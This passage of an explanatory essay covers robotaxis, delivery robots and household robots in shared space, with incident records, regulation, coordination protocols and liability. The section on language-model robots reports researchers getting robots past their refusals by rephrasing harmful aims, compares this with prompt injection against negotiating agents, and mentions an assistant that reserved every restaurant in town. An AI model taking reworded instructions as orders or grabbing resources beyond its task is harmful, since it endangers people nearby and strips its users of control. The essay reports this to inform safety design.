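But a single operator's cars would also share the same software and remote staff, so one fault could stop them all. Suppose a city has 900 robotaxis, and in any large emergency each company has a 10% chance of a fault that stops its whole fleet. With one company, there is a 10% chance that all 900 cars stop. With three companies of 300 cars each and unrelated faults, that chance falls to 0.1%, but the chance that at least one fleet stops rises to 27%. On average, 90 cars stop in both cases. Splitting the cars among three companies therefore makes a citywide stoppage less likely but makes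 it more likely that some streets are blocked, and one blocked street can be enough to delay an ambulance.

Some critics blame the pressure to expand. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, an American consumer group, told the Austin American-Statesman that the companies want to grow very quickly to appeal to investors, and called this dangerous. Rivalry could strengthen that pressure, since a company that delays its launch may lose passengers to one that doesn't. But a monopolist would have investors too, and could save money by employing fewer remote operators. The known blockages don't show how much of the haste, if any, comes from rivalry.

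### What Austin's records show

Austin has collected reports of problems with driverless cars since July 2023. City staff compile them from other departments and from public calls to 311, the number for non-emergency services, and update an online database every week. By the end of April 2026, the database held 248 reports, including collisions, near misses, stalled cars and cars that ignored police.

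In a quarter of the reports from July 2023 to June 2026, the cars had blocked traffic or ignored an officer's directions, according to the Austin American-Statesman article quoted in the Off the Kuff blog post *More robotaxi safety issues*. If the total had changed little since April, a quarter would be about 60 reports.

That share does not measure how often such problems occur. The City of Austin warns that it does not validate the reports and that they may not cover every incident. The database also leaves out incidents that people post only on social media. Police officers and firefighters are probably more likely than cyclists to report a car that gets in their way, which would raise the share. The reports also don't show how many emergencies the cars passed without trouble.

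The newspaper also counted crashes in Austin from June 2025 to about mid-July 2026. The fleet sizes below come from Bray's slides for the city, which date from near the start of that period.

| Company | Cars in Austin, August 2025 | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | More than 100 | 113 |
| Avride | About 40 | 24 |
| Tesla | About 20 | 20 |
| Zoox | About 20 | 2 |

Waymo had more than five times as many crashes as Tesla, but it also had at least five times as many cars. Crashes per car would also be a poor comparison, because the fleets grew at different rates and a car that carries passengers all day covers more miles than one used for occasional tests. In August 2025, Zoox's cars in Austin were converted Toyotas rather than its own robotaxis. Like California's crash counts, these totals don't account for mileage or fault, and they don't measure how often a car delayed an ambulance.

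### The federal regulator's demand

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency crews (NHTSA, 2026). He said cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Morrison rejected the idea that emergencies are rare exceptions for which a car need not be ready. He called the inability to handle them a "functional insufficiency", which suggests a defect in the product.

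The incidents continued after the Austin shooting. DeLatte (2026) reports in *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* that a deputy constable in Dallas had to drive an empty Waymo out of the way of crews responding to a fatal gas explosion.

In its letter, NHTSA said it would schedule meetings by the end of July to hear the companies' solutions. It named no company and set no penalty. Some news reports overstated this as an order for the companies to explain themselves by the end of the month. Because the agency asked for meetings rather than written replies, the companies did not have to tell the public what they proposed. *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) reported on 15 July that NHTSA had not opened a safety investigation into the issue. Waymo declined to comment to Axios for the article.

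That same day, Zoox reported that its software could fail to detect heavy smoke and let a car enter an active emergency scene, according to a recall notice from NHTSA (2026). The recall covered the driving systems of 105 vehicles, and Zoox updated the software. The recall was probably not a response to the letter, since Zoox's report and the letter have the same date.

NHTSA has also begun work on national performance standards for driverless cars. In a strategy published on 3 September, its parent department promised to continue defect investigations and recalls, but the strategy creates no binding obligations, according to Mondaq's *The Road Ahead For Driverless Vehicles*. Waymo's November recall addressed one version of the problem, in which a car drove on after losing sight of a traffic officer.

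On 14 September, after the letter, an empty Waymo got in the way of an Austin fire engine that was trying to turn into a hotel driveway with its lights flashing. A hotel guest, David Munoz, filmed the encounter. AutoSpies describes it as a slow standoff but gives neither its length nor its cause. The car may have again failed to recognise an emergency, or it may have had nowhere to go. "Standoff" describes how the encounter looked rather than why it happened, since fire engines and robotaxis don't compete for passengers.

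That autumn NHTSA proposed a common standard for optional blue-green lamps that would show police and other road users when a car is driving itself. An officer would then know at once that shouted instructions to a driver won't work. But Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles* quotes a public comment from Maxim Vovenko, who warned that human drivers might cut in front of a marked car because they expect it to yield.

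## Delivery robots on pavements and robots in homes

Delivery robots cause similar problems for pedestrians, though at lower speeds. These wheeled boxes carry meals and groceries over short distances. The customer gets a delivery and the company earns a fee, but people on the pavement have to make room for the robot.

### Which companies share the same pavements

Coco Robotics received its licence for Chicago in November 2024, and Serve Robotics started there in September 2025, according to CBS News' *Chicago Ald. Daniel La Spata seeks feedback about rolling delivery robots*. Both companies also work in Los Angeles and Miami, according to Coco Robotics' (2026) list of markets and a slightly older account of Serve's cities in Jacobs' *Robots on the sidewalk*. Coco also lists Jersey City, where Avride has delivered for Uber Eats. Avride, one of the robotaxi companies in Texas, also runs the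 Uber Eats robots that arrived in Philadelphia in March 2026.

Robots from rival companies can meet on the same pavement. Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* (2026) mentions a standoff between two robots in Miami that ended when one backed out. The article does not name their owners, so they may have belonged to the same company.

In September 2026, a crowd of Coco delivery robots blocked a pavement in Chicago. Coco told ABC7 Chicago that a deployment error had made several robots change route at once as they left their station for the day (*Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk*, 2026). Coco cleared them within minutes. All the robots had one owner, so rivalry did not cause the blockage.

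Rivalry may matter more by increasing the number of robots. Each company gains from adding robots to a busy street, and pedestrians have to cope with all the fleets. A single company would consider the delays its robots caused one another, but it would have no more reason than two rivals to consider the time pedestrians lose.

### Collisions in Tallinn, Jersey City and Chicago

On 26 October 2026, a delivery robot in Tallinn, Estonia, drove onto a crossing against a red light as a city bus approached. The driver braked hard, but the bus hit the robot. Passengers fell or were thrown from their seats, and the city's transport company said up to nine were injured, according to Infobae's *Un robot de reparto pasó un semáforo en rojo, chocó un autobús* (2026). Starship Technologies built the robot and Bolt operated it.

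El Cronista's *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene* reports Starship's explanation that the robot failed to read the traffic lights, possibly because it was dark and there was a lit billboard behind them. The signals for pedestrians and cars also lined up from where the robot stood, and its light sensor was not working properly. If this explanation is right, the accident was simply a malfunction.

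The transport company said the robot left before the police came. Starship denied that the robot had fled, saying it waited about ten minutes and then contacted the support team so that it could get off the road. Both accounts could be true if the police took longer than that to arrive.

Starship's robots have made 11 million deliveries and travelled 24 million kilometres, according to dpa's *Lieferroboter baut Unfall mit Bus und fährt weiter* (2026). The company said they had crossed this junction safely more than 4,000 times. But if robots cross a junction 20 times a day, one failure in 4,000 crossings would still mean an accident about every 200 days. A single accident cannot establish the true rate, but a junction with a confusing billboard could be much more dangerous than the average one.

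In October 2025, a 32-year-old man was cycling home from work in Jersey City when, he says, an Avride robot suddenly cut in front of him. He went over the handlebars and suffered concussion and a broken collarbone, according to *배달 로봇 때문에 뇌진탕·골절” 자전거 타다 추락한 30대 美남성, 소송 예고* (이, 2026). The robot then tried to continue its delivery, and onlookers blocked it with their legs. Avride, which had claimed on its website that its robots never collide with people, confirmed that an incident took place but would not discuss it because of the legal dispute. *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) reports another case, a lawsuit by a woman who says a robot struck her repeatedly.

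In March 2026, a Serve delivery robot and a Coco delivery robot each shattered the glass of a Chicago bus shelter within a few days of each other (*Food delivery robots shatter 2 Chicago bus shelters*, The Spokesman-Review). Both companies said nobody was hurt. Coco called its collision the first of its kind in more than a million miles of deliveries and promised to pay for the repair, according to Fox Business' *Delivery robots shatter Chicago bus shelter glass in separate incidents*. Both robots may have failed to detect the glass, but neither company had announced a cause.

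### Disabled people on the same pavement

Mark Chaney-Gay, who has cerebral palsy, was riding a mobility scooter in West Hollywood in September 2025 when he tried to overtake a Serve robot. He told CBS News' *West Hollywood man with cerebral palsy voices concerns after collision* (2025) that the robot followed him when he went right, then cut him off and braked when he went left. The two collided. He was unhurt, but said he would have fallen if he had been on crutches.

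In the video, the robot seems to be fighting him for the pavement. Serve said the robot had moved into his path because of the system that predicts where pedestrians want to go so that it can give way. Two people who meet in a corridor sometimes make the same mistake when both step to the same side. Similarly, a feature meant to keep Waymo's cars out of the way of school buses made them drive past the buses illegally.

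Serve also said that a full stop is the robot's "fail safe state". But a stationary robot can endanger wheelchair users. *Co-designing Accessible Public Robots* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a disability researcher who could not get her wheelchair past a robot that had stopped on a dropped kerb, the short ramp between road and pavement. When she described this on Twitter, the company briefly withdrew the robot, but some people accused her of whining because no car had hit her.

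Han and colleagues interviewed 15 people with mobility disabilities, who felt that robots would force them to compete for space on the pavement. The researchers showed them videos and pictures of delivery robots, so their answers partly concern imagined encounters. Eight robotics practitioners said that companies often think about accessibility only after something has gone wrong.

The robots could also help some disabled people. Coco shares information about obstacles its robots detect, such as badly parked scooters and building works, with BlindSquare, a navigation app for blind people. The app gives a spoken warning when the user is about ten metres from the obstacle. This is the company's own description, and the service does not stop the robots from being obstacles themselves.

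### Unpaid help from passers-by

Most people move out of a delivery robot's way. The organiser of a Chicago petition against the robots told CBS News that when one came towards him with its headlights on, he and his companions "instinctively got out of its way". If pedestrians reliably yield by reflex, a robot doesn't need to threaten anyone to win the game of chicken.

Researchers call such adjustments "accommodation work". *Walking with Robots* (Brown, Pelikan and Broth, 2026) reviews several studies of it, including one of an early robot service in Tallinn, where passers-by freed robots stuck in snow. The robots' cute appearance seems to have encouraged people to help.

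Brown and colleagues filmed six hours of cleaning robots at work in a large European airport. The robots were good at avoiding collisions but poor at fitting in with the people around them. Robots repeatedly stopped abruptly, which made people stop too, and then nobody knew who should go first. The robots also failed to recognise that people walking a little apart might belong together.

Each adjustment is tiny. Serve told CBS News that it had 50 robots in Chicago (*Chicago delivery robot pilot program expansion opposed by majority*). If each robot delayed 200 people a day by three seconds, they would lose more than eight hours a day in total, or about one employee's shift. The numbers other than the fleet size are invented, but they show how a company can benefit from a lot of free labour without any one person noticing much. Similarly, the racing programs on stock exchanges cost very little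 on each trade but a lot in total.

Not everyone helps a stuck delivery robot. In *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) placed a robot with an "on delivery" sign in three public places over nine days and made it appear stuck. Lenses on the robot opened when it needed help, and anyone who bent down to look through them could see what it was having trouble with. Most people walked past. They then added a waving flag, which made little difference, and later tried a beep.

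The same researchers avoided a spoken request because participants in an earlier laboratory study had found it impolite. Some people enjoy rescuing a robot, and doing so clears the pavement for others. But a company that can rely on volunteers has less reason to employ people to rescue its robots, or to keep the robots off pavements where they get stuck.

### How cities have responded

Chicago's robots operate under a trial that ends in May 2027 unless the city council extends it. Daniel La Spata, who represents one of the city's wards, asked residents whether the robots should expand there. Nearly 84% of more than 750 responses were strongly opposed. People with strong feelings are more likely to answer such a survey, so it does not measure opinion across the ward. One resident told CBS News that the robots "stop for you, they move out of the way". La Spata had already temporarily barred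 Serve from the ward. Futurism's *Large Area of Chicago Bans Delivery Robots After Resident Outcry* reports that he then refused to let Coco expand beyond the part of the ward where it already operated.

Other cities have been stricter. Toronto has kept robots off its pavements since 2021, and San Francisco restricts them to less busy areas, according to MyJoyOnline's *'We had to get out of the way'*. In Glendale, California, councillors said the robots appeared without warning and they did not know at first which company had sent them. Serve had made more than 17,000 deliveries there in just over a year, according to CBS News' *Glendale sees robot delivery fleet boom*. The mayor wants to suspend the service until the city understands its effects, though another councillor said the robots were useful and were not causing accidents.

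*The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think* (McClure, 2026) reports that more than 20 US states treat delivery robots as pedestrians. Pennsylvania is one of them, and it allows robots that weigh up to 500 pounds when empty and travel at up to 12 miles an hour. Drivers must give way to a robot at a crossing, and the robot must give way to people on foot and cyclists, according to the Hindustan Times article *Retired college professor, 78, arrested for blocking delivery robot in Philadelphia*.

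Carolyn Marvin, a retired Penn professor, spent months standing in front of Uber Eats robots to protest against the loss of delivery jobs. On 14 October 2026, police told her to let one pass and arrested her for disorderly conduct when she repeatedly refused. *A retired Penn professor has been blocking Uber Eats robots for months* (Hunt, 2026) gives her account of the arrest. She plans to contest the charge as a violation of her right to free speech.

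Marvin told CNN she had thought she had more rights than the robot. On the pavement she does, since it has to yield to her, and it apparently did. She was charged because she refused to obey the police. But in practice the officers were clearing the way for a private company's delivery, in which the waiting customer also had an interest.

### When a frightened person might use force

Marvin's protest was peaceful, and she did not claim to be afraid of the robot. Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson (2023), in *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law*, argue that someone who is afraid could sometimes be justified in damaging or even destroying one. Their argument runs as follows:

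1. American law generally allows people to use force if they reasonably believe that they are about to suffer physical harm. The belief can be reasonable and still be wrong.
2. Most people know little about what a robot can do or what its movements mean. A mistaken fear of a robot is therefore easier to excuse than a mistaken fear of a person.
3. The force must be in proportion to the threat.
4. A robot is property and has no right to protect itself. Destroying it can therefore be proportionate to a threat that would not justify badly injuring a person.

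Zhu and colleagues imagine a tired person walking home alone at night. A robot follows quietly, keeping a constant distance for safety, then speeds up to pass on the left. Each choice follows a sensible rule, but the person hears something behind them in the dark suddenly come closer. If they turn and kick the robot, they may have acted in self-defence, even though it would never have touched them.

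The second step relies on how people read each other's behaviour. Zhu and colleagues cite an old American case, *Rowe v. United States*, in which a man kicked another man and then stepped back. The court held that this restored his right to defend himself, because people understand stepping back as leaving a fight. Robots have no equally familiar signal. In another of the imagined cases, a legged robot bumps into someone at a corner and sits down to show that it is harmless, which alarms the person further. Copying human manners may not solve this, since one experiment found that people trusted a robot more when it approached quickly but trusted a person more when the person approached slowly.

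This second step is also the easiest part of the argument to challenge. Fear of an unfamiliar machine is easier to justify on the first encounter than after a year of passing the same slow delivery robots every day. A court might also doubt that harm was about to happen if the robot had only been following someone. The researchers are engineers and computer scientists who reason from general principles and imagined cases, but self-defence law differs from state to state.

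The self-defence argument does not excuse force after the danger has passed, so once the cyclist in Jersey City was on the ground, smashing the robot merely as punishment would not have been self-defence. The argument also does not cover fear of being filmed, because American courts have so far required a physical threat. In Philadelphia, where people have kicked and overturned robots, the police warn that anyone who damages one could face charges, according to Infobae's *Bloquear robots que hacen domicilios puede llevarte a la cárcel* (2026).

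Zhu and colleagues want companies to state publicly that a person's safety always comes before the robot's, even if protecting the person means the robot is destroyed. That might reassure people who feel threatened, but it might also give vandals an excuse to damage robots, so a company would have to make clear that the promise applies only to physical danger.

### Whom a household robot works for

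Users live with a household robot, whereas they usually see a delivery robot only at the door. The household robot's maker may still benefit from what it records, what it buys and who can operate it remotely.

Two lawsuits in Chicago show how such a conflict can arise even at a customer's door. Vanguardia's *Batalla contra los robots de reparto de comida arriba a los tribunales* reports that two customers sued Coco and Serve in October 2026, alleging that the companies scanned their faces and hands without consent. One of them, Mitchell Breidinger, had ordered groceries and needed to stand close to a Coco robot to enter a code. He also alleges that a remote operator watched the delivery live.

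The plaintiffs in both lawsuits allege that the companies keep video and sensor data to train AI systems. They also allege that Coco shared data with OpenAI and others, and they cite Serve's statements about licensing its data to other firms. Coco and Serve reject the accusations and deny collecting biometric data, which are body measurements that can identify a person. Coco says it shares only navigation data. No court has yet decided who is right.

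A household robot would have far more to record. Its creator could use pictures of cluttered kitchens and unusual furniture to improve the next model, whereas its user only wants the kitchen cleaned. The pictures would also show visitors and children who hadn't agreed to be recorded. Companies also make robots look friendly, which may lead people to forget that the robots are recording them. Jacobs quotes the AI scholar Joanna Bryson, who says of delivery robots that "they're actually cameras and microphones of corporations."

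The maker could also profit from the robot's shopping, much as the website in the running-shoes example profits from its commission. The robot could restock the kitchen from its maker's shop at higher prices, and an owner who had bought it to avoid such chores would be unlikely to compare prices. A recommendation to use the maker's repair service would be even harder to check, because few owners could tell whether a joint needed replacing.

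These household examples are hypothetical, but delivery apps already make a similar choice for their customers. Both men in the Chicago lawsuits say the app assigned them a robot they had not asked for, and restaurant staff told CBS News that the delivery services decide between a robot and a human driver. Serve describes robot delivery as optional, and Uber Eats lets customers opt out. But customers who don't know they can opt out will get whichever courier suits the company.

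Remote staff make robots more useful, but they also make privacy harder to protect. McClure notes that human supervisors step in when delivery robots get into difficulty. The same help inside a home would let an employee see into the kitchen or bedroom. A company could ask permission each time and show a light whenever somebody was watching, but the user would have to trust the company's own software. Covering the camera would not require that trust, but it would stop most robots from working.

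### Why robots that run on language models are harder to contain

A robot that can run quickly may still be bad at housework. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) describes a humanoid robot that ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human record. The year before, robots had needed more than two and a half hours. But the robot had its own lane on a track mapped in advance, and a support crew followed in case something broke. A home is full of unmapped objects that move every day.

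Older industrial robots avoid this problem because they repeat a fixed program. If an arm can reach two metres, engineers can install a laser that stops the arm when somebody crosses the beam, or put a fence just beyond the arm's reach, which protects people even if the program is wrong.

The robots now entering homes and hospitals increasingly run on foundation models, the large AI systems that also power chatbots. When a user asks such a robot to clean up a spill, it looks at the room, works out what the user probably wants and makes a plan. This lets it attempt jobs that nobody specifically programmed it to do, though it may do them badly. Its maker cannot list all its actions in advance, and cannot fence it off because it has to work near the people it helps.

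Forbidding particular movements does not solve the problem either. In Barez's example, a robot pouring from a kettle makes the same movement whether the boiling water goes into a mug or onto a child's hand, so it has to understand the situation as well as the movement.

The robot also takes instructions in ordinary language, so other people can try to instruct it too. Barez and his colleagues tested several robots and, using only text, got them to do or plan dangerous things. The robots refused openly harmful commands but accepted some of the same aims in a different form. This is a physical counterpart of the prompt injection that worked on negotiating agents, except that a robot's mistake can injure someone.

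The researchers were trying to defeat the robots' safeguards, so the tests do not show how often this would happen in a home, or that a passing stranger could do it. But a household robot hears guests, children and the television as well as its owner, and it may read labels and letters. Its maker would have to ensure that it treats most of these words as information, not orders.

Barez therefore wants protection that works even when the AI is wrong, such as zones around people that the robot's arms cannot enter and a physical emergency brake. The brake is easier to justify than the zones, because a robot that could never reach towards a person could not hand them a cup or help them out of a chair. For those jobs, its maker would need to limit the arm's speed and force instead, though a slow, gentle arm can still spill boiling water.

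## Rules and protocols for rival robots, and who is liable

A limit on speed or force makes a robot safer, but it doesn't settle which of two robots should give way. A company that owns both can decide that itself. Rival companies need a shared rule or a way for their robots to coordinate on the spot. If neither prevents damage, a court may have to decide who pays for it.

### Robots that cooperate by default

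In *Designed to Cooperate*, Loke (2021) argues that machines with different owners should cooperate by default when they share public space, and consider alternatives only if there are problems. For example, delivery robots from rival companies would go in single file where a pavement narrows, even if that slowed them down, and would warn each other of hazards. A robot might need a certificate of cooperative behaviour before it could operate in public.

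Loke illustrates the benefit with the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. The first payoff in each cell belongs to the hunter on the left, and *p* > *q* > *r*.

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts rabbit |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag (cooperate) | *p*, *p* | *r*, *q* |
| Hunt rabbit (independent) | *q*, *r* | *q*, *q* |

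Suppose *p* is 4, *q* is 3 and *r* is 0. If both hunt the stag, each gets 4. A hunter who went after a rabbit instead would get only 3, so neither has a reason to break a rule that tells both to cooperate.

Without such a rule, they might still end up chasing rabbits. Each then gets 3, and neither would switch alone, because a lone stag hunter gets nothing. If *x* is the probability that the other hunter goes for the stag, hunting the stag yields 4*x* on average, which is more than 3 only when *x* is above 3/4. Cooperation is therefore the best strategy only for a hunter who is fairly sure the other will cooperate, although Loke calls it clearly the best. This is the best argument for certificates, since a robot that recognises a certified partner can be fairly sure that the partner will cooperate.

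The idea comes from the philosopher Immanuel Kant, who held that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow. Loke applies it in two ways, which can lead to different choices. A robot can cooperate first, or it can ask what it would want all the robots to do. If a rabbit were worth more than half of a shared stag, so that *q* was greater than *p*, two hunters who cooperated first would still go after the stag, but they would go after rabbits if they asked what they would want everyone to do.

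Two cars that meet on a narrow street are in a game of chicken rather than a stag hunt, because cooperating there usually means giving way. With the payoffs used for the Austin standoff, a company that knew its rival's cars always yielded would do best to have its own cars always go. Human drivers could also exploit cars that always yield, as the public comment reported by Land Line warned.

Loke acknowledges that others may take advantage of a cooperative machine, and the rule lets the machine try something else when cooperation fails. But the alternatives are worse for cars than for pricing software. Calvano's programs could punish a price cut with another price cut, whereas a car that punishes a rival by refusing to yield may hit someone.

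A rule that specifies which car yields would work better than one that requires both to be polite. Suppose the car nearer to a passing place must always back up. That car loses 2 if it backs up and 100 if it refuses, while the other loses nothing if it goes and 1 if it hesitates. Once both cars know the rule, neither gains by breaking it. Loke suggests that robots could download "cooperation rules" from a platform run for a city or neighbourhood, and such a convention would fit well among them.

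Certificates would still have limits. Loke points out that nobody can test a robot in every situation it might meet. A car can also follow the right rule but misjudge the situation, for instance by mistaking the front of a Zoox for its rear.

### Booking and buying a place at a junction

Kurt Dresner and Peter Stone, computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin, proposed a more precise protocol in 2004. A computer called an intersection manager controls each junction and divides it into a grid of small squares. Cars book their way across:

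1. An approaching car sends its expected arrival time, speed, size and direction.
2. The manager simulates the car's path and works out which squares it will occupy at each moment.
3. If no other car has booked those squares for those moments, the manager confirms the booking.
4. Otherwise it refuses, and the car slows down and asks again.

Suppose car A has booked a square from 10.0 to 11.2 seconds from now, and car B requests it from 10.8 to 12.0. The manager rejects the request, so B slows slightly and requests 11.3 to 12.5 instead. This delays B by half a second, whereas a red light might have delayed it by half a minute. In Dresner and Stone's simulations, cars lost far less time than at ordinary traffic lights. The researchers later added signals for human drivers and priority for lanes with an emergency vehicle.

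Like a stock exchange, the manager handles every request, so it needs similar protection against abuse. A car's program might book several slots and use only one, like the assistant that reserved every restaurant in town, so the manager would have to limit each car to one booking. The system also needs a computer wherever cars might meet. It could have prevented the Austin standoff only if the city had installed one for that street as well as for its junctions.

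First come, first served doesn't account for who is in a hurry. Stone and other researchers later studied auctions in which cars bid for the right to cross first. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid.

Suppose the car that crosses second waits ten seconds. Car A's passenger would pay 30 cents to avoid that wait, and car B's would pay 12 cents. If both cars bid these amounts, A goes first and pays B's bid of 12 cents, a gain of 18 cents. If A had bid 20 cents, it would still have paid 12, and if it had bid 10, it would have crossed second and missed that gain. If B had bid 35 cents to get ahead, it would have paid A's bid of 30 cents for something worth 12 cents to its passenger. Each car therefore does best by bidding what avoiding the wait is worth to its passenger.

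The auction ignores pedestrians because they do not bid. Suppose six people want to cross in front of both cars, and each would pay 10 cents to go first. Going first is worth 60 cents to them in total, while the two cars would together lose only 42 cents by waiting another ten seconds. The pedestrians should cross first, but the auction sends car A. A city could bid on the pedestrians' behalf or reserve time for them regardless of the cars' bids. Either way, it would have to decide what their time is worth.

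A bid also depends on how much money a passenger has. A nurse late for a shift might be able to afford 12 cents, while a rich passenger in no hurry offers 30. On a trip with 20 such junctions, the rich passenger would pay $2.40 to save a little over three minutes, and people who could not afford to bid would wait. In a robotaxi, the operator might bid instead, using its budget to make its service faster than a rival's. If two equally rich operators both raised their bids, neither would get ahead, much like the trading firms that all bought faster links. Whoever ran the auction would at least receive the money and could spend it on the people kept waiting.

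One remedy is to give each user's agent an equal amount of a special currency to bid on shared resources. *Virtual Agent Economies* suggests this for AI agents in general, based on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's theory of fair distribution. A fair result would pass Dworkin's "envy test", meaning that nobody would prefer another person's purchases and unspent money to their own. The nurse could then save currency for days when being late mattered. But a more capable agent might still bid more cleverly with the same budget. Most pedestrians would have no agent, and the paper acknowledges that people without agents would need some other protection.

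### Robots that pay each other

*Virtual Agent Economies* also sketches direct bargaining between robots. Physical work takes energy, and a robot can only be in one place at a time, so robot A might pay robot B to do a job near B. Before accepting, B could pay a third agent, C, to check whether the price was fair and whether a better request was available. C has no body but has location data for many other robots. A and B could also share their sensor data with C.

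Suppose the job would cost A 60 cents and B 20. If A pays B any amount in between to do it, both are better off. If C reports that another robot nearby will pay 50 cents for similar work, B won't accept less than that. The exchange saves energy, but the price doesn't account for the inconvenience to pedestrians who have to make room for B on its way.

In another of the paper's examples, two assistants want the same holiday accommodation for their users, and one pays the other to give way. Payments could also settle which of two cars goes first on a narrow street. If going first is worth 30 cents to car A's passenger and backing up costs car B's passenger 12 cents, A could pay B 20 cents and both passengers would gain.

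However, a company whose cars are paid to move has a reason to put them in the way. An empty robotaxi could wait in a narrow street at night and charge every car that needed to get past. A market for giving way would therefore need rules about who was entitled to be on the street. Paying the loser would also distort the second-price auction, because the loser's bid sets the price. If A's payment went to B instead of the city, B would gain by bidding 29 cents rather than 12.

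The paper predicts that negotiation between agents will become faster and faster, as trading did, and that users whose agents have the most computing power and information will have the advantage. But a single traffic controller may not be the best alternative. The paper cites a 2025 traffic model by Geffner and colleagues in which a planner controlling most of the vehicles could not both make participation worthwhile for everyone and withstand competition, and in which competition was essential for the best overall result. The paper's robot examples are sketches that have not been tested on a street.

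### What rival cars tell each other now

No public evidence shows that Waymo, Tesla and Zoox directly exchange messages or hazard warnings. An article on 凤凰网 goes further, saying that cars from different companies in Austin each rely on their own sensors and software and cannot communicate or coordinate at all. The article is a weak source, but the filmed standoff gives no reason to doubt this claim.

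Standards bodies such as ETSI in Europe and SAE in the United States have developed common formats for simple messages that let cars warn each other at junctions and merging lanes, according to Loke. A car sends its position, speed and direction several times a second. Land Line's *Cybersecurity concerns fuel OOIDA’s support for Connected Vehicle bill* (2026) gives the range as about 300 metres. NHTSA proposed in 2017 to require this equipment in new American cars but withdrew the proposal in 2023, so two rival robotaxis may have no way to receive each other's messages.

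If the Waymo in Austin did mistake the front of the Zoox for its rear, the Zoox could have corrected the error by broadcasting its position and direction of travel, without any bargaining. But if each car knew where the other was and expected it to back up, they would still have needed a rule to decide which one should.

Messages can also be false. A car that acts on every message could pull over for an ambulance that doesn't exist, much as the MIT negotiators obeyed instructions from their opponents. Digital signatures can prove which device sent a message, but not that its contents are true. American politicians are currently more worried about who makes the equipment. In early December 2026 the House of Representatives was due to consider the Connected Vehicle Security Act, which would ban future imports of Chinese cars and their connected components, Land Line reports.

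The closest thing to a shared protocol for robotaxis is an electronic order from local emergency officials to clear an area. Under the rules described in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), officials can send this order to every company. The companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes and keep others out. A company whose cars stay may face restrictions on its permit. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the official sets how long the order lasts and can extend it.

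In Austin, by contrast, Waymo set its own exclusion zone after the March shooting. California's system only requires Waymo and Tesla to obey the same message, so their cars don't have to communicate with each other. A city could use a similar system to announce which cars give way on a narrow street.

### Two cars and one injured pedestrian

Suppose self-driving cars from companies A and B meet on a narrow street. A's car edges forward. B's car backs up to make room, A's car follows, and B's car reverses over the kerb and breaks a pedestrian's leg. The pedestrian would not have been hurt if A's car had waited or if B's had stopped at the kerb. Each company argues that its car reacted sensibly to the other.

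The pedestrian's most obvious claim is against the creator of B's car, because software that reverses into a person is arguably defective. The pedestrian could also argue that A's software was defective because it kept advancing on a car that was trying to make room. The operator could be liable for its own carelessness, for example if it knew its cars behaved badly on such streets and sent them there anyway. If the cars were Waymo's, the defect and carelessness claims would both be against Waymo, but in the Tallinn bus accident they would be against different companies, because Starship built the delivery robot and Bolt operated it.

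If a remote assistant had wrongly told B's car that the way behind was clear, that mistake would also be part of the case. Employers normally pay for mistakes their staff make at work, but the assistant may work for a contractor and may be abroad. Speedway Media's *Who Gets a Ticket When a Driverless Car Is Pulled Over?* (2026) reports that Waymo's remote assistants are often in the Philippines. California's new rules set licensing and training standards for these workers, and a court could compare what the company did with those standards.

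The passengers would probably not be liable, since they chose the destination but not the car's path. A passenger who interfered with the car could be, and the driver of a private Tesla is in a different position because they have to supervise the software. An agent's mandate of the kind Anthropic has considered might show what a passenger authorised, but the pedestrian would not be a party to it.

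In the United States, how A and B would split the damages depends mostly on state law. Suppose the damages are $100,000, including $60,000 for medical bills and lost wages, and a jury holds B 60% responsible and A 40%. In Texas, a court can make a defendant who is more than half responsible pay everything, so the pedestrian could collect all $100,000 from B but only $40,000 from A. In California, either company might have to pay the full $60,000 plus its own share of the rest, so A could owe $76,000. A company that pays more than its share can normally recover the excess from the other. Robotaxi companies tend to have enough money to pay, so the pedestrian's harder problem is proving what each car did and why.

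### California's notices and federal plans

Since 1 July 2026, California police have been able to cite robotaxi companies by issuing a "notice of AV noncompliance". The notice goes to the manufacturer because it is "responsible for correcting the behavior", according to a DMV spokesman quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026). The DMV then reviews the incident and investigates if necessary. The manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

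A notice doesn't compensate the pedestrian, but it could help in a lawsuit because it creates an official record soon after the accident. Garcia (2026), in *Calif. AV Notices Reshape Crash Data Preservation, Discovery*, expects the process to affect how companies respond to crashes and what they must hand over in civil cases. But in the narrow-street accident, the police might issue a notice only to B, whose car mounted the kerb. A's car may have broken no traffic law by edging forward, even though it helped to cause the injury.

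The federal government has not settled who pays in such a case either. Soon after NHTSA demanded solutions to interference at emergency scenes, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the government was working on requirements for how driverless cars behave. Behaviour tests could eventually give courts a standard for judging both A's and B's cars, especially if the tests included encounters with another company's car.

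NHTSA's October proposal for optional marker lamps is more modest. The agency cites a survey in which more than 80% of drivers wanted to be able to identify driverless cars, according to Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026). A's car could detect from a lamp that B's car has no human driver, but not which company's rules B's car follows or whether it will yield.

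### The new European rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer is liable if a defect in its product injures someone, even if the manufacturer was not careless. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so the delivery robot that collided with the Tallinn bus in October falls under the older rules.

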